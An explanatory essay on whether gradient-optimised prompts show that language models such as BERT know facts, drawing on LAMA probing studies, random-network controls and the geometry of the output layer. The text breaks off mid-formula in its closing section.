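# Can an Optimised Input Show That a Neural Network Knows a Fact?

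## What is the argument from optimised inputs to knowledge, and what is the objection?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every piece of text that could come next or fill a gap. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the probabilities fit a very large body of writing. The smaller version of BERT, a 2018 Google model used in much of the early research, has 110 million weights. Since the training text is full of facts, the weights can come to encode facts too, and researchers have long tried to find out which ones.

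One way to test whether a network knows a fact is to have a program start from an arbitrary prompt and change it step by step, using the network's gradients, until the network outputs the fact. The experimenter then concludes that the network already held the fact. *Give Me the Facts!* (Youssef, Koraş and colleagues, 2023) points out that counting the facts stored in models helps explain how they perform on other tasks and bears on whether they could replace databases. Auditors would also like to use such searches to check whether a developer has deleted something from a model, and evaluators would like to use them to find abilities that ordinary questions miss. All of these uses assume that the answer came from the network, but the search may have written it into the input.

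### Tokens, embeddings and bits

Software first splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, including "Florence". The model replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers also set during training (768 numbers in the smaller BERT). In an invented example with two numbers per token, "Florence" might be (0.9, 0.2), "Rome" (0.8, 0.3) and "banana" (−0.5, 0.7). Layers of arithmetic turn the embeddings of the whole input into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities that sum to one.

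Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) published such probabilities for the larger BERT model in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*. One of their test sentences was "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___", where the correct answer is Florence. If their scores are natural logarithms, as is usual, Rome and Florence each had a probability of about 17 per cent, and Naples had 15 per cent. BERT can fill a gap anywhere in a sentence, whereas most current models predict only the next token, but the argument is the same for both.

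The surprisal of an outcome, measured in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability. A fair coin landing heads has a surprisal of 1 bit. Florence, in the sentence about Conti, has a surprisal of 2.6 bits. A token picked at random from the roughly 21,000 that Petroni and colleagues allowed as answers would have 14.4 bits.

A frozen network is one whose weights the experimenter keeps fixed while changing only its input. A randomly initialised network is one that has not been trained, with each weight drawn at random by software, for instance from a bell curve centred on zero. A randomly initialised network built to BERT's design has the same layers and the same 110 million weights to set, but it has not learned from any text, including sentences about Dante.

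### How a search finds a prompt

A hard prompt consists of tokens from the vocabulary, as in "Dante was born in ___". *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used gradient search to find another, "Hall Overton fireplacemade antique son alto ___", meant to elicit the kind of music that the musician Hall Overton played.

A soft prompt is a sequence of freely chosen vectors, called soft tokens, used in place of the embeddings of real tokens. *Learning How to Ask* (Qin and Eisner, 2021) gives the example of the prompt "___ performed until his death in ___", which suits the singer Cab Calloway but fits the painter Mary Cassatt badly. A soft version can shift the vectors for "performed" and "his" until they no longer imply a stage career or a man. The shifted vectors may be far from the embedding of any word. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) analyses a soft prompt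 of 256 vectors that moves a frozen model's next-token probabilities most of the way to those of a further-trained model, and finds that the vectors can't be read as words.

Suppose the prompt is "Dante" followed by five soft tokens and a gap, and the target, the output that the search should make more probable, is "Florence". With 768 numbers in each vector, the program has 3,840 numbers to set. It starts with random values or values copied from real words, runs the network and records the surprisal of "Florence", say 12 bits. It then works backwards through the network's arithmetic to compute the gradient, which gives, for each number, how much the surprisal would rise or fall if that number increased slightly. The program moves every number a small step in the direction that lowers the surprisal. The next run might give 11.7 bits, and the program repeats the cycle until "Florence" is the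 most probable output. The network's weights are used in every calculation but never change.

A hard prompt needs a different procedure because the program can't adjust a token by a small step and can only exchange it for another token. Shin and colleagues use the gradient to rank the possible exchanges. At a given position, the program takes the gradient of the target's log-probability with respect to the embedding there. It then scores each token in the vocabulary by multiplying the token's embedding number by number with the gradient and adding up the products. If the gradient were (2, −1), a token with embedding (1.5, −0.5) would score 3.5 and a token with embedding (−1, 1) would score −3, so the program would prefer the first. These scores are estimates, because the gradient is accurate only close to the current embedding. The program therefore takes the 10 or 100 tokens with the highest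 scores, runs the network on each, and keeps the one that gives the target the highest probability.

### The lower-bound argument

Petroni and colleagues tested how much factual and commonsense knowledge a model holds straight after its training on text, and how it compares with a knowledge base, a database built to store facts. Most of the facts in their test, LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), are triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, place of birth, Florence). For most relations, the team wrote one template by hand, inserted the subject and left the object blank. They defined a model as knowing a fact if it filled the blank correctly. On the largest part of LAMA, which has 34,039 facts across 41 relations, the smaller BERT model ranked the right object first 31.1 per cent of the time.

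From there the reasoning goes as follows.

1. "Dante was born in ___" states the subject and the relation and leaves out the object.
2. If the network nevertheless ranks Florence first, then, guesswork aside, the information that singled out Florence came from the weights.
3. If the network ranks something else first, it may still hold the fact, because another wording might have worked.
4. The score is therefore a lower bound on what the network knows, and better prompts can bring the bound closer to the truth.
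5. A gradient search is an efficient way of finding better prompts, so any fact it draws out is a fact the network already held.

Good evidence shows that a prompt's wording affects whether a model appears to know a fact. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, asked BERT who made DirectX, a piece of Microsoft software. With "DirectX is developed by ___", the top answer was Intel, and Microsoft came second. Microsoft came narrowly first with "DirectX is created by ___", and clearly first with "___ released the DirectX", a pattern mined from Wikipedia. A test that used only the first, hand-written prompt would have counted the fact as unknown. Newer models still have this problem. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that rewording only the wrong options in a multiple-choice test lowered the accuracy of three smaller models by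 12 or 13 per cent, and that frontier models are also sensitive to phrasing.

Successive teams raised the bound by finding better prompts for the same model. The gradient searches came from Shin and colleagues, from Qin and Eisner, and from Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*.

| Prompts put to the smaller BERT | Source | LAMA facts correct |
|---|---|---|
| One hand-written template per relation | Petroni and colleagues | 31.1% |
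| Best single mined or paraphrased prompt | Jiang and colleagues | 34.1% |
| Weighted combination of such prompts | Jiang and colleagues | 39.6% |
| Hard prompt from gradient search | Shin and colleagues | 43.3% |
| Soft prompt from gradient search | Zhong and colleagues | 48.6% |
| Mixture of soft prompts | Qin and Eisner | 50.7% |

Shin and colleagues concluded from their result that BERT contains more factual knowledge than earlier work had estimated, and Qin and Eisner drew the same conclusion from theirs. The idea still appears in recent papers. *Whispering to a Blackbox* (2026) describes the knowledge as already latent in the frozen weights and the prompt as a key that unlocks it, and a 2026 paper on models that handle images and text is titled *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*.

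### The objection

A person can write "Dante was born in ___" without knowing the answer, but a gradient search needs the answer from the start, because each step adjusts the input to make "Florence" more probable. The finished input may work because it is a good question, but it may equally work because it now contains the answer in a form nobody can read. *Modeling Code* (2025) describes soft prompting as a way to provide information to a model, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the input only unlocks what the model already knows.

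Even ordinary words can push a model towards an answer. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) placed a wrong word and a question mark, such as "Talk?", in front of LAMA's statements. BERT's accuracy falls steeply when such irrelevant material precedes the question, according to the review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021). Shin and colleagues barred proper nouns and the answers in the training data from their hard prompts to stop the search from "cheating". This filter keeps the search from inserting an answer directly, but it cannot exclude a string of tokens that seem unrelated to the answer and have the same effect. No equivalent filter exists for soft tokens, which are not words.

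A successful search is good evidence that a network knows a fact only if the search succeeds much less often when the network doesn't know it. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a search works on 95 of every 100 facts a network holds and on 5 of every 100 it cannot hold. A success is then 19 times more likely when the network has the fact, so someone who began at even odds should move to 19 to 1. If the search also works on 95 of every 100 facts the network cannot hold, a success should leave the odds unchanged. Zhong and colleagues got some correct answers even from a random network, so they asked whether scores from optimised prompts still counted as a lower bound on what a network knows.

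BERT may still have the facts, and plain questions bring out many of them. The objection is that a search can succeed whether or not the network has the fact, so success alone does not show that it does.

### What "knows" has to mean here

Settling such cases requires a definition of "knows" that refers to the source of an answer. LAMA's definition is based only on the output. *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024) likewise counts a model as having mastered a piece of knowledge if it answers the corresponding question correctly. A more useful working definition is causal. A network knows a fact if its output of the fact depends on information that training put into the weights, and if it would not have produced that output had the fact been missing from its training.

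We could compare the original network with a matched control network, trained in the same way on the same text minus everything that states or implies where Dante was born. If an input produces "Florence" from the original but not from the control, the original's weights supplied the information, which is called elicitation. If the input produces "Florence" equally readily from both, the input supplied the information, which is called forcing.

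Mixtures of the two are common. In the sentence about Conti, the surprisal of Florence was 2.6 bits, against 14.4 for a random pick, so a search needs to add little information to move Florence into first place. But much of that 11.8-bit difference may have nothing to do with Conti, because the words "was born in" call for a place and an Italian name makes an Italian city likely. A control network trained without any mention of Conti could show most of the same difference.

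The working definition is deliberately narrow. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) sets out five philosophical accounts of knowledge and what each would require of a language model. One account requires a strong form of belief, in which the model also accepts whatever follows from the fact and nothing that contradicts it. A model that completes "Lionel Messi plays for ___" with "Inter Miami" but does not place his home in Miami would not meet that standard. Other accounts require a justification, or an answer produced by aiming at the truth. The working definition requires none of these, nor understanding. A bare association between "Dante" and "Florence" would satisfy it, provided that training put the association there.

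### One known answer, or many unseen ones

Experiments with optimised inputs come in two designs, and the objection bears on them differently.

In one design, the experimenter has a single known answer and optimises an input to produce it. For example, the experimenter optimises all 3,840 numbers of a five-vector soft prompt to make one network output "Florence" for Dante, then judges success by the same output that the search was maximising. An auditor who tries to recover a supposedly deleted passage is usually in this position, because the auditor already has the passage.

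The other design uses one prompt for a whole relation. Zhong and colleagues optimised each of their soft prompts on 800 pairs of subject and object, minimising the average of −log p(object) over the pairs, and used another 200 to monitor the search. They then froze the prompt as well as the network, inserted subjects from LAMA and counted the correct answers. The test facts were held out from the search. If Dante is among the test subjects, his birthplace was never a target during optimisation, so the search cannot have encoded in the prompt that he was born in Florence.

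This is much better evidence, assuming that the training facts don't help predict the test facts. As Zhong and colleagues put it, knowing that Dante was born in Florence should not help predict where John Donne was born. The assumption seems safe for birthplaces but less so for native languages, another of LAMA's relations, where Jiang and colleagues found that more than half of the correct answers are "French".

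## Have random networks really been made to output facts?

Zhong and colleagues tested the assumption that a relation's training facts don't help to predict its test facts, and found it false for many of LAMA's relations. They also ran their prompt search on a copy of BERT with random weights, and it gave the right answer for about a fifth of the test facts. The claim that random networks output facts comes from this experiment, and how to interpret it depends on which answers the network got right.

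### The search on pretrained BERT

The test facts were again those of LAMA's largest part. Its 41 relations come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and have up to 1,000 test facts each. Shin and colleagues had collected the 800 training facts and 200 development facts per relation for AutoPrompt, their search for hard prompts.

Zhong and colleagues call their own search OptiPrompt. It places five or ten soft tokens between the subject and the gap, starts them at random values and adjusts them while BERT stays frozen. Another version starts from a hand-written template. In "Dante is ___ citizen", for example, the program replaces "is" and "citizen" with two soft tokens and starts them at the embeddings of those words. In every version the program minimises this loss, separately for each relation:

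L = −(1/N) Σ log P(o | s, v₁, …, vₘ)

The sum runs over the N = 800 training pairs of subject s and object o, v₁ to vₘ are the soft tokens, and P is the probability that the frozen network gives to o in the gap. With natural logarithms, an object with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. All 800 subjects share the same soft tokens. If most of the objects are the same word, the program can therefore lower the loss a lot by making that word probable after any subject.

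The program goes through the training facts ten times in batches of 16, making 500 small adjustments per relation. On pretrained BERT, five soft tokens gave 47.6 per cent correct, ten gave 48.1, and the version that starts from a template gave 48.6. Hand-written templates gave 31.1 per cent and AutoPrompt gave 42.2. Shin and colleagues reported a slightly higher figure for AutoPrompt, probably because the two teams allowed different lists of answer words. On the two relations about capital cities, OptiPrompt did worse than the hand-written templates; its best score was 60.7 per cent, against their 68.0.

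### What the training facts give away

OptiPrompt's best score is 6.4 points above AutoPrompt's. Zhong and colleagues asked whether this means BERT holds 6.4 per cent more facts than earlier work had found. They fitted two simple classifiers, without a language model, to see how much a search could learn from the training facts alone.

One classifier uses only the class prior, which is how often each object occurs for a relation. It always predicts the relation's most common object in the training facts, whatever the subject, and is right for 17.3 per cent of the test facts.

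The other classifier, Naive Bayes, also uses the words in the subject's name. It multiplies an object's overall frequency by a factor for each word, which is larger the more often that word appeared with that object in training. It adds one to every count so that a new pairing doesn't reduce the product to zero. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70 of the 800 products in the training facts come from the most common manufacturer and 20 come from Chevrolet. On frequency alone, the most common manufacturer is ahead by 3.5 to 1. If the word "Chevrolet" occurs in 15 of the Chevrolet names and in none of the other manufacturer's, the adjusted counts are 16 and 1. These favour Chevrolet by about 16 to 1, which outweighs the difference in frequency, so the classifier correctly answers "Chevrolet" for the Chevrolet Impala.

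Naive Bayes predicts 24.6 per cent of the test facts correctly overall. On "manufacturer" it scores 62.0 per cent, compared with 8.9 for the class prior. On "member of" it scores 59.6 per cent, compared with 2.2, apparently because it learns that anything with "football" in its name belongs to FIFA. On the two relations about capitals it scores 0.3 per cent. The training facts therefore help a lot in predicting test facts for some relations, but hardly at all for others.

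### Two controls with random weights

A classifier can exploit these patterns, but a prompt for a frozen network might be too weak to do so. Zhong and colleagues tested this with two controls. In one, they replaced all of BERT's weights with random values, so any success beyond chance had to come from optimising the prompt on the training facts.

In the other, they redrew only the embeddings and kept the trained layers. BERT uses the same embeddings to score the tokens it might output, so this scrambles both its input and its output. Each word still has its own vector, but the vectors for "Chevrolet" and "Honda" no longer carry anything that BERT had learned about cars.

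The team then compared four models on a smaller test set, limited to facts whose object is a single token for all four models. RoBERTa and ALBERT are variants of BERT. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Network | AutoPrompt, pretrained | AutoPrompt, random | OptiPrompt, pretrained | OptiPrompt, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | 44.6 | 0.0 | 50.8 | 19.9 |
| BERT, larger | 44.5 | 0.1 | 52.7 | 19.3 |
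| RoBERTa, larger | 38.6 | 0.0 | 47.8 | 19.6 |
| ALBERT | 33.2 | 0.0 | 44.6 | 16.9 |

The soft prompts got correct answers out of all four random networks, but the hard prompts got almost none. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a random network makes the search for hard prompts more difficult. They ran that search for only 1,000 iterations per relation, so a working hard prompt may still exist where the search found none.

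The random networks' zero scores also don't show that AutoPrompt's results on trained networks reflect knowledge of facts. For six relations, its prompts make pretrained BERT give the most common training answer in more than 95 per cent of test cases. When the tokens "explorers voting municipal → consecrated" follow a person's name, BERT answers "bishop" for every person in the "position held" relation.

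Adding one word to an ordinary sentence can have a similar effect. One of the prompts that Jiang and colleagues found by mining and paraphrasing adds only "a" to the hand-written "has the position of ___". With the added word, BERT answers "bishop" in 50.9 per cent of cases, up from 9.5 per cent. The correct answer is "bishop" in 27.3 per cent of cases.

### What the 19.9 per cent consists of

The published breakdown by relation covers the full test set, where the random network did slightly worse than on the reduced one. Its average score over the 41 relations is 16.6 per cent, of which 15.9 points come from facts whose object is the most common one in the training facts. The table shows seven of the relations, in per cent. The second column gives the part of the random network's score that comes from the most common answer.

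| Relation | Random network, OptiPrompt | From the commonest answer | Pretrained BERT, OptiPrompt | Pretrained BERT, hand-written template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 72.3 | 72.3 | 86.3 | 25.4 |
| Native language | 60.1 | 60.1 | 86.8 | 72.2 |
| Genre | 55.3 | 55.3 | 63.6 | 0.8 |
| Languages spoken | 25.3 | 7.3 | 76.1 | 65.0 |
| Country of citizenship | 10.0 | 10.0 | 47.1 | 0.0 |
| Place of birth | 0.3 | 0.0 | 20.6 | 21.1 |
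| Capital | 0.0 | 0.0 | 61.3 | 62.1 |

For the "continent" relation, 72 per cent of the facts have the object "Antarctica". The optimised prompt makes the random network answer "Antarctica" whatever the subject, and this alone gives it a score of 72.3 per cent. The same happens with "French" for the "native language" relation.

When no single object is the right answer for many of the subjects, the random network gets almost no facts right. It gave the correct birthplace for about three of 944 people and the correct capital for none of 702 places. The search used the birthplaces of 800 other people, but it did not make a random network output Dante's birthplace.

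"Languages spoken" is the clear exception. The random network scored 25.3 per cent, and only 7.3 points of that came from the most common answer. It answered "English" for some people and "French" for others. Zhong and colleagues could not say what rule it followed. It may have given each answer about as often as it appeared in the training facts, regardless of the person. Or the search may have found soft tokens that make use of names, since even a random network always turns "Jean" into one vector and "John" into another.

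To decide, one could check whether French speakers are more common among the people for whom the network answered "French" than in the whole test set. If they are, the network's answers depend on names. The rule linking names to languages would still have come from the training facts, because random weights contain no such rule.

The control with redrawn embeddings shows more of this learning. It averages 20.3 per cent over the 41 relations, and 4.4 points of that come from something other than the most common answer. On "member of", OptiPrompt reached 45.8 per cent, with 2.2 points coming from the most common answer. A soft prompt can evidently pick up a rule like the one linking football to FIFA when the trained layers are in place.

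The table also shows that OptiPrompt's gains on pretrained BERT come from relations where the random network scores well too. On "genre", the hand-written template scored 0.8 per cent and OptiPrompt 63.6, but the random network scored 55.3 with the same method, so the gain need not reflect a large amount of hidden knowledge. On "place of birth" and "capital", where the random network scored close to zero, OptiPrompt did no better than the hand-written templates.

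The results for "country of citizenship" support prompt search. The template ends in "is ___ citizen", which calls for an adjective, but LAMA's answers are names of countries. For Jens Evensen, a Norwegian, BERT output "Danish". OptiPrompt raised BERT's score from 0.0 to 47.1 per cent, while the random network reached only 10.0. Much of this gain probably comes from replacing a bad template with a better prompt.

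### Why the difference does not count known facts

Subtracting 19.9 from 50.8 leaves 30.9 per cent, but this does not measure the share of facts that BERT knows, which could be higher or lower.

Subtracting the random network's score can underestimate what BERT knows, because the two sets of correct answers overlap. BERT may know that a certain glacier is in Antarctica, but if the random network also gets that fact right, the subtraction removes it. For "native language" facts, subtracting the random network's score from OptiPrompt's leaves 26.7 per cent, but an ordinary hand-written sentence, with no search, gets 72.2 per cent of those facts out of pretrained BERT.

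An optimised prompt can also hide facts. One of Jiang and colleagues' prompts made BERT correctly place Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Europe, but AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt both made it answer "Antarctica".

The difference can be too high because a search may exploit the training facts better with a trained network than with a random one. Zhong and colleagues retrained all of a random network's weights on the training facts and found that the best constant answer for birthplaces scores at least 6 per cent. Their soft prompt for the random network scored 0.3 per cent, less than even this simple strategy would achieve.

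Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, provide stronger evidence from GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI. They gave each distinct word an arbitrary part-of-speech label and optimised a prefix, a set of vectors that acts on every layer of the frozen network, to make GPT-2 output these labels. GPT-2 could not have learned the labels from its training text, because the experimenters had made them up. With the optimised prefix, pretrained GPT-2 gave the arbitrary label in 74.5 per cent of cases. A random GPT-2 did so in 7.7 per cent, barely more than the 6.6 per cent that comes from always giving the most common label. A search can thus put far more new information into a trained network's output than into a random one's, so the score on a random network may seriously understate what the search contributed. A later section covers whether a random network is the right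 control at all.

The random networks are more useful for comparing models. On the reduced test set, the larger BERT beat the smaller one by 1.9 points when both had pretrained weights, but did slightly worse than the smaller one when both had random weights. Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign that the larger model stores 1 or 2 per cent more of the facts, since it does not seem to be better at exploiting the training data.

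### Easy facts and hard facts

Besides subtracting totals, the team sorted the individual facts into easy and hard ones. A fact counts as easy if at least one of three models fitted to the training facts predicts it: Naive Bayes, a BERT with redrawn embeddings, or a fully random BERT. The team fitted the two BERTs by adjusting all their weights rather than a prompt. There are 10,546 easy facts and 23,493 hard ones. The table gives the percentage that pretrained BERT got right with each kind of prompt.

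| Prompts | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| Mined and paraphrased | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 |

OptiPrompt scores 34.1 points higher than the hand-written templates on the easy facts and 8.7 points higher on the hard ones. AutoPrompt gains only 2.4 points on the hard facts. Most of the apparent new knowledge therefore consists of facts that a model could have predicted without BERT's pretraining.

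OptiPrompt's gain on the hard facts is still useful. One hard fact is that the Norwegian politician Francis Hagerup worked in Oslo. BERT answered "London", the most common answer in the training data, with the mined prompt, "Copenhagen" with AutoPrompt, and "Oslo" with OptiPrompt.

Zhong and colleagues do not claim that the hard facts are free of influence from the training data. Three models failed to predict them, but a fourth might succeed. For example, in their own results with redrawn embeddings, OptiPrompt got 11.8 per cent of the "capital" facts right, or about 83 of 702. Only two "capital" facts count as easy, so OptiPrompt got roughly 80 of the hard ones right on a network whose embeddings held no information about any country or city. The prompt may have made the trained layers copy a word from the subject into the gap, which would give the right answer for Sarajevo Canton, whose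 capital is Sarajevo.

The easy facts raise the opposite problem, because BERT may know many of them as well. Hand-written templates, which nobody had optimised on the training facts, got 41.5 per cent of the easy facts right. The team lists four possible sources for any answer: the class prior, a link between the answer and words in the subject's name, BERT's general information about words, and real information about the subject. The split cannot show which source produced a given answer.

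Later work has still used the split as a test. In *SPE*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2022) optimised soft prompts that work in both directions. BERT generates up to 15 candidate objects for a subject, and the method then checks how well BERT can recover the subject from each one. Compared with P-tuning, an earlier soft-prompt method, this improved accuracy by 4.2 points on the hard facts and 1.5 on the easy ones. The team concludes that the improvement does not simply come from shallow pattern matching. That is reasonable, but it depends on how well the split identifies facts that can't be guessed from the training data. Their examples also show that the old fault persists in P-tuning, whose top answer for the continent of the Marshall Islands was "Antarctica".

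### The second citation, and generative networks

Youssef and colleagues state in their survey that optimised prompts can retrieve facts even from randomly initialised models. They cite two papers for this, the one by Zhong and colleagues and a later one on hard prompts, but the later paper contains no experiment on a random network.

Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues (2023) ran AutoPrompt on a pretrained RoBERTa in *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts*. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When they shuffled the tokens of the optimised prompts, accuracy on one dataset fell from 68.3 to 54.2 per cent. Prompts optimised on that dataset scored 36.1 per cent on a second dataset for the same task, close to guessing among three options. These results suggest that hard prompts can fit the quirks of their training examples,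 but they are not evidence about untrained networks.

Ishibashi and colleagues list some of AutoPrompt's scores for retrieving facts from pretrained models. For the music that a person plays, BERT's score rises from 0.7 per cent with a hand-written template to 59.95 per cent with the tokens "freaking genre orchestra fiction acid". Zhong and colleagues found that this is one of six prompts for which BERT gives the most common object, here "jazz", in more than 95 per cent of cases.

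That leaves one experiment on facts, and it used networks that fill gaps. Current language models generate text from left to right, and the work on random networks of this kind has used outputs other than facts. Besides testing the arbitrary labels, Li, Cotterell and Sachan optimised prefixes for five real language tasks, such as naming a word's part of speech. On that task, pretrained GPT-2 scored 94.3 per cent and random GPT-2 scored 13.1 per cent. Always giving the most common label scores 12.6 per cent. On three of the other tasks, the random network scored exactly the same as always giving the most common label. The team notes that this agrees with what Zhong and colleagues had seen in BERT.

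A more recent experiment, reported in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), used soft prompts with an untrained transformer, the same type of network as BERT and GPT-2. The network had to predict the next flip of a coin of unknown bias from the flips so far. The best possible method estimates the chance of heads as (heads + 1) / (flips + 2), so after 7 heads in 10 flips it gives 8/12, or 0.67. With an optimised soft prompt, the untrained transformer predicted almost as well as this method, although it did poorly on sequences longer than the 50 flips used for optimisation. A constant answer could not do this, because the right prediction changes with every flip. A random network can therefore do more than repeat one word, but counting coin flips is very different from producing a fact about a named person.

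Two other results could be mistaken for replications. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes soft tokens that make language models output random strings, but these models are trained. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) studies random networks, but its result is a mathematical proof that suitable soft prompts exist.

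### Which version of the claim holds

A soft prompt optimised on 800 facts can make a random network of BERT's design give the right object for 17 to 20 per cent of held-out facts, averaged over LAMA's relations. It works almost entirely by making the network repeat each relation's most common object. This is established for soft prompts and for networks that fill in gaps. No random network in these experiments produced a useful number of held-out facts that are particular to their subjects, such as birthplaces or capitals, and hard prompts produced almost nothing.

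A correct held-out answer is thus much better evidence of knowledge for some relations than for others. On "continent", OptiPrompt succeeds only 1.2 times as often with pretrained weights as with random ones. On "place of birth", it succeeds about 70 times as often. The second ratio makes the method look better than it is, because the search on the random network missed the accuracy it could easily have gained by always giving the same answer. Retraining all of the random network's weights on the training facts gives 6.4 per cent accuracy, which reduces the ratio to about 3.

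Zhong and colleagues optimised each prompt for many facts at once, such as the birthplaces of 800 people. Their near-zero scores on birthplaces therefore don't show that a search with the single target "Florence" would fail on a random network. Their result on continents suggests that it could succeed. An experimenter who tested the prompt on only one Antarctic glacier would have seen a random network output the right continent.

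## Why can an untrained network be steered to an arbitrary answer?

A soft prompt could make a random BERT answer "Antarctica" after any subject because a network picks its output word in the last step, where it multiplies a vector by a fixed table of numbers. Whoever controls that vector can usually choose the word, even if training has never changed the numbers in the table.

### A readout with four words

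This last step, the readout, has one row of numbers for each word. To score a word, the network multiplies each number in the word's row by the matching number in the vector from the earlier layers, then adds up the products. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose a readout has four words, with two numbers each, and an experimenter can choose the incoming vector (a, b) freely. The question is where Dante was born.

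| Word | Row | Score for (a, b) | Score for (1, 0) | Score for (0, 1) | Score for (0, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | (1, 0) | a | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Naples | (−1, 1) | b − a | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| banana | (−1, −1) | −a − b | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Florence | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The vector (1, 0) makes Rome win, (0, 1) makes Naples win and (0, −1) makes "banana" win. No vector makes Florence win alone. Its score is always 0, so the other three scores would all have to be negative. But twice Rome's score plus the scores of Naples and "banana" is 2a + (b − a) + (−a − b), which always equals 0, and negative numbers can't add up to 0. At best, Florence ties with the others at (0, 0), where every word has a probability of 25 per cent.

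Florence is the true answer, and it is the only word the experimenter can't make the network output. If Florence and "banana" swapped rows, the experimenter could easily produce Florence but not "banana", because only the positions of the rows matter. If we plot the rows as points and stretch a rubber band around them, a word can score higher than all the others exactly when its row is a corner of the resulting shape. Here the shape is a triangle, and Florence's row lies inside it.

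A longer vector gives a more confident answer. With (1, 0), Rome has a probability of 61 per cent, or a surprisal of 0.7 bits. The vector (5, 0) points in the same direction but raises the probability to 99.3 per cent and lowers the surprisal to 0.01 bits.

### Why almost any word can win in a large network

With two numbers per row, most words in a large vocabulary are out of reach. If a readout had 30,000 words and the numbers in their rows were drawn at random from a bell curve, fewer than 20 words would be corners. With 768 numbers per row, as in the smaller BERT, practically every word would be a corner.

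An untrained network can be steered to a target word by using that word's own row of the table as the vector. Suppose every number in the table comes independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The target's score is then the sum of 768 squares, which is close to 768. Any other word's score is the sum of 768 products that are as often negative as positive, so they mostly cancel. Such a sum has a standard deviation of about 28, the square root of 768, so the highest score among 30,000 other words would be around 115, some 650 points below the target's.

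If a readout has no more words than numbers per row, and no row is a linear combination of the others, the experimenter can give each word any score by solving a system of linear equations, one per word. BERT has far more words than numbers per row, so the scores can't all be chosen independently, but giving one word the highest score requires much less control.

The rows of a trained network are not random, and training could leave one word's row in the middle of the others, like Florence's in the example. No vector would then give that word the highest score. The geometry doesn't make this more likely for false answers than for true ones.

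### How a prompt can control an attention layer

A soft prompt can't directly set the vector at the readout, because the network's layers lie between the prompt and the readout. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (August 2026) proves that a prompt can still control the output of a small random network.

The network has a single attention layer, which compares the last input vector, the query, with every input vector, including itself, and gives each a score. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The layer also computes a value from each vector and outputs the weighted average of these values. It uses random, untrained matrices to compute both the scores and the values.

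The task is to reproduce a function f that assigns a number to every point x. The experimenter has n examples, the points x₁ to xₙ with their target values y₁ to yₙ. A statistical method from the 1960s, the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, predicts the value at a new point by averaging the target values, with more weight on nearby examples:

K(x) = Σ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²) yᵢ / Σ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²)

Both sums run over the n examples, and h sets how quickly an example's weight falls with distance. Suppose the examples are at 0 and 1, with target values 10 and 20, and h is 0.5. At x = 0.2 the two exponentials are 0.92 and 0.28, so the estimate is (0.92 × 10 + 0.28 × 20) / (0.92 + 0.28), or 12.3.

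An attention layer computes an average of the same form. Its scores act as the exponents, and the values it averages act as the target values. The proof therefore gives the prompt one soft token pᵢ for each example and chooses its numbers to satisfy these equations:

1. A·pᵢ = xᵢ / h²
2. b·pᵢ = −‖xᵢ‖² / 2h² + β
3. c·pᵢ = yᵢ

The matrix A and the vectors b and c come from the frozen weights. Equations 1 and 2 make the attention score of pᵢ match the exponent in the formula, except for the part that depends only on x, which cancels from the numerator and denominator. The query also attends to itself, which adds a term that the formula doesn't have. Adding the constant β to the score of every soft token shrinks this term by a factor of e^β relative to the rest.

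Equation 3 sets the soft token's value equal to the target value. If x has three coordinates, there are five equations in all, because equation 1 counts once per coordinate. Each soft token in the paper's experiments has 256 numbers, so there are 256 unknowns. Such a system has a solution unless the rows on the left-hand side are linearly dependent, which has probability zero with random Gaussian weights. The paper uses the shortest vector that satisfies all the equations.

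The prompt thus contains the answers, and the network only averages values that come from the prompt. The experimenter writes yᵢ into the soft token pᵢ, and anyone with the frozen weights can read it back by computing c·pᵢ. False target values would change only the right-hand side of equation 3, so the system would be just as easy to solve.

With a single example, the exponentials cancel and K(x) equals y₁ for every x. A prompt of one soft token can therefore make this network give the same answer to every question. An experimenter who has one question and its known answer can use such a prompt to produce that answer.

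The proof is about numbers, but a short argument extends this case to words. If the prompt repeats one soft token many times, the copies together outweigh the query, and the layer's output approaches the vector of values computed from that token. This vector is the token multiplied by a square random matrix, which is invertible with probability one. The experimenter can therefore choose a soft token that produces any desired vector, including one that gives "Florence" the highest score at the readout.

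### What the control costs

For more than one answer, the price is a longer prompt. The expected squared error of the prompted network falls at the rate

n^(−2α / (2α + d))

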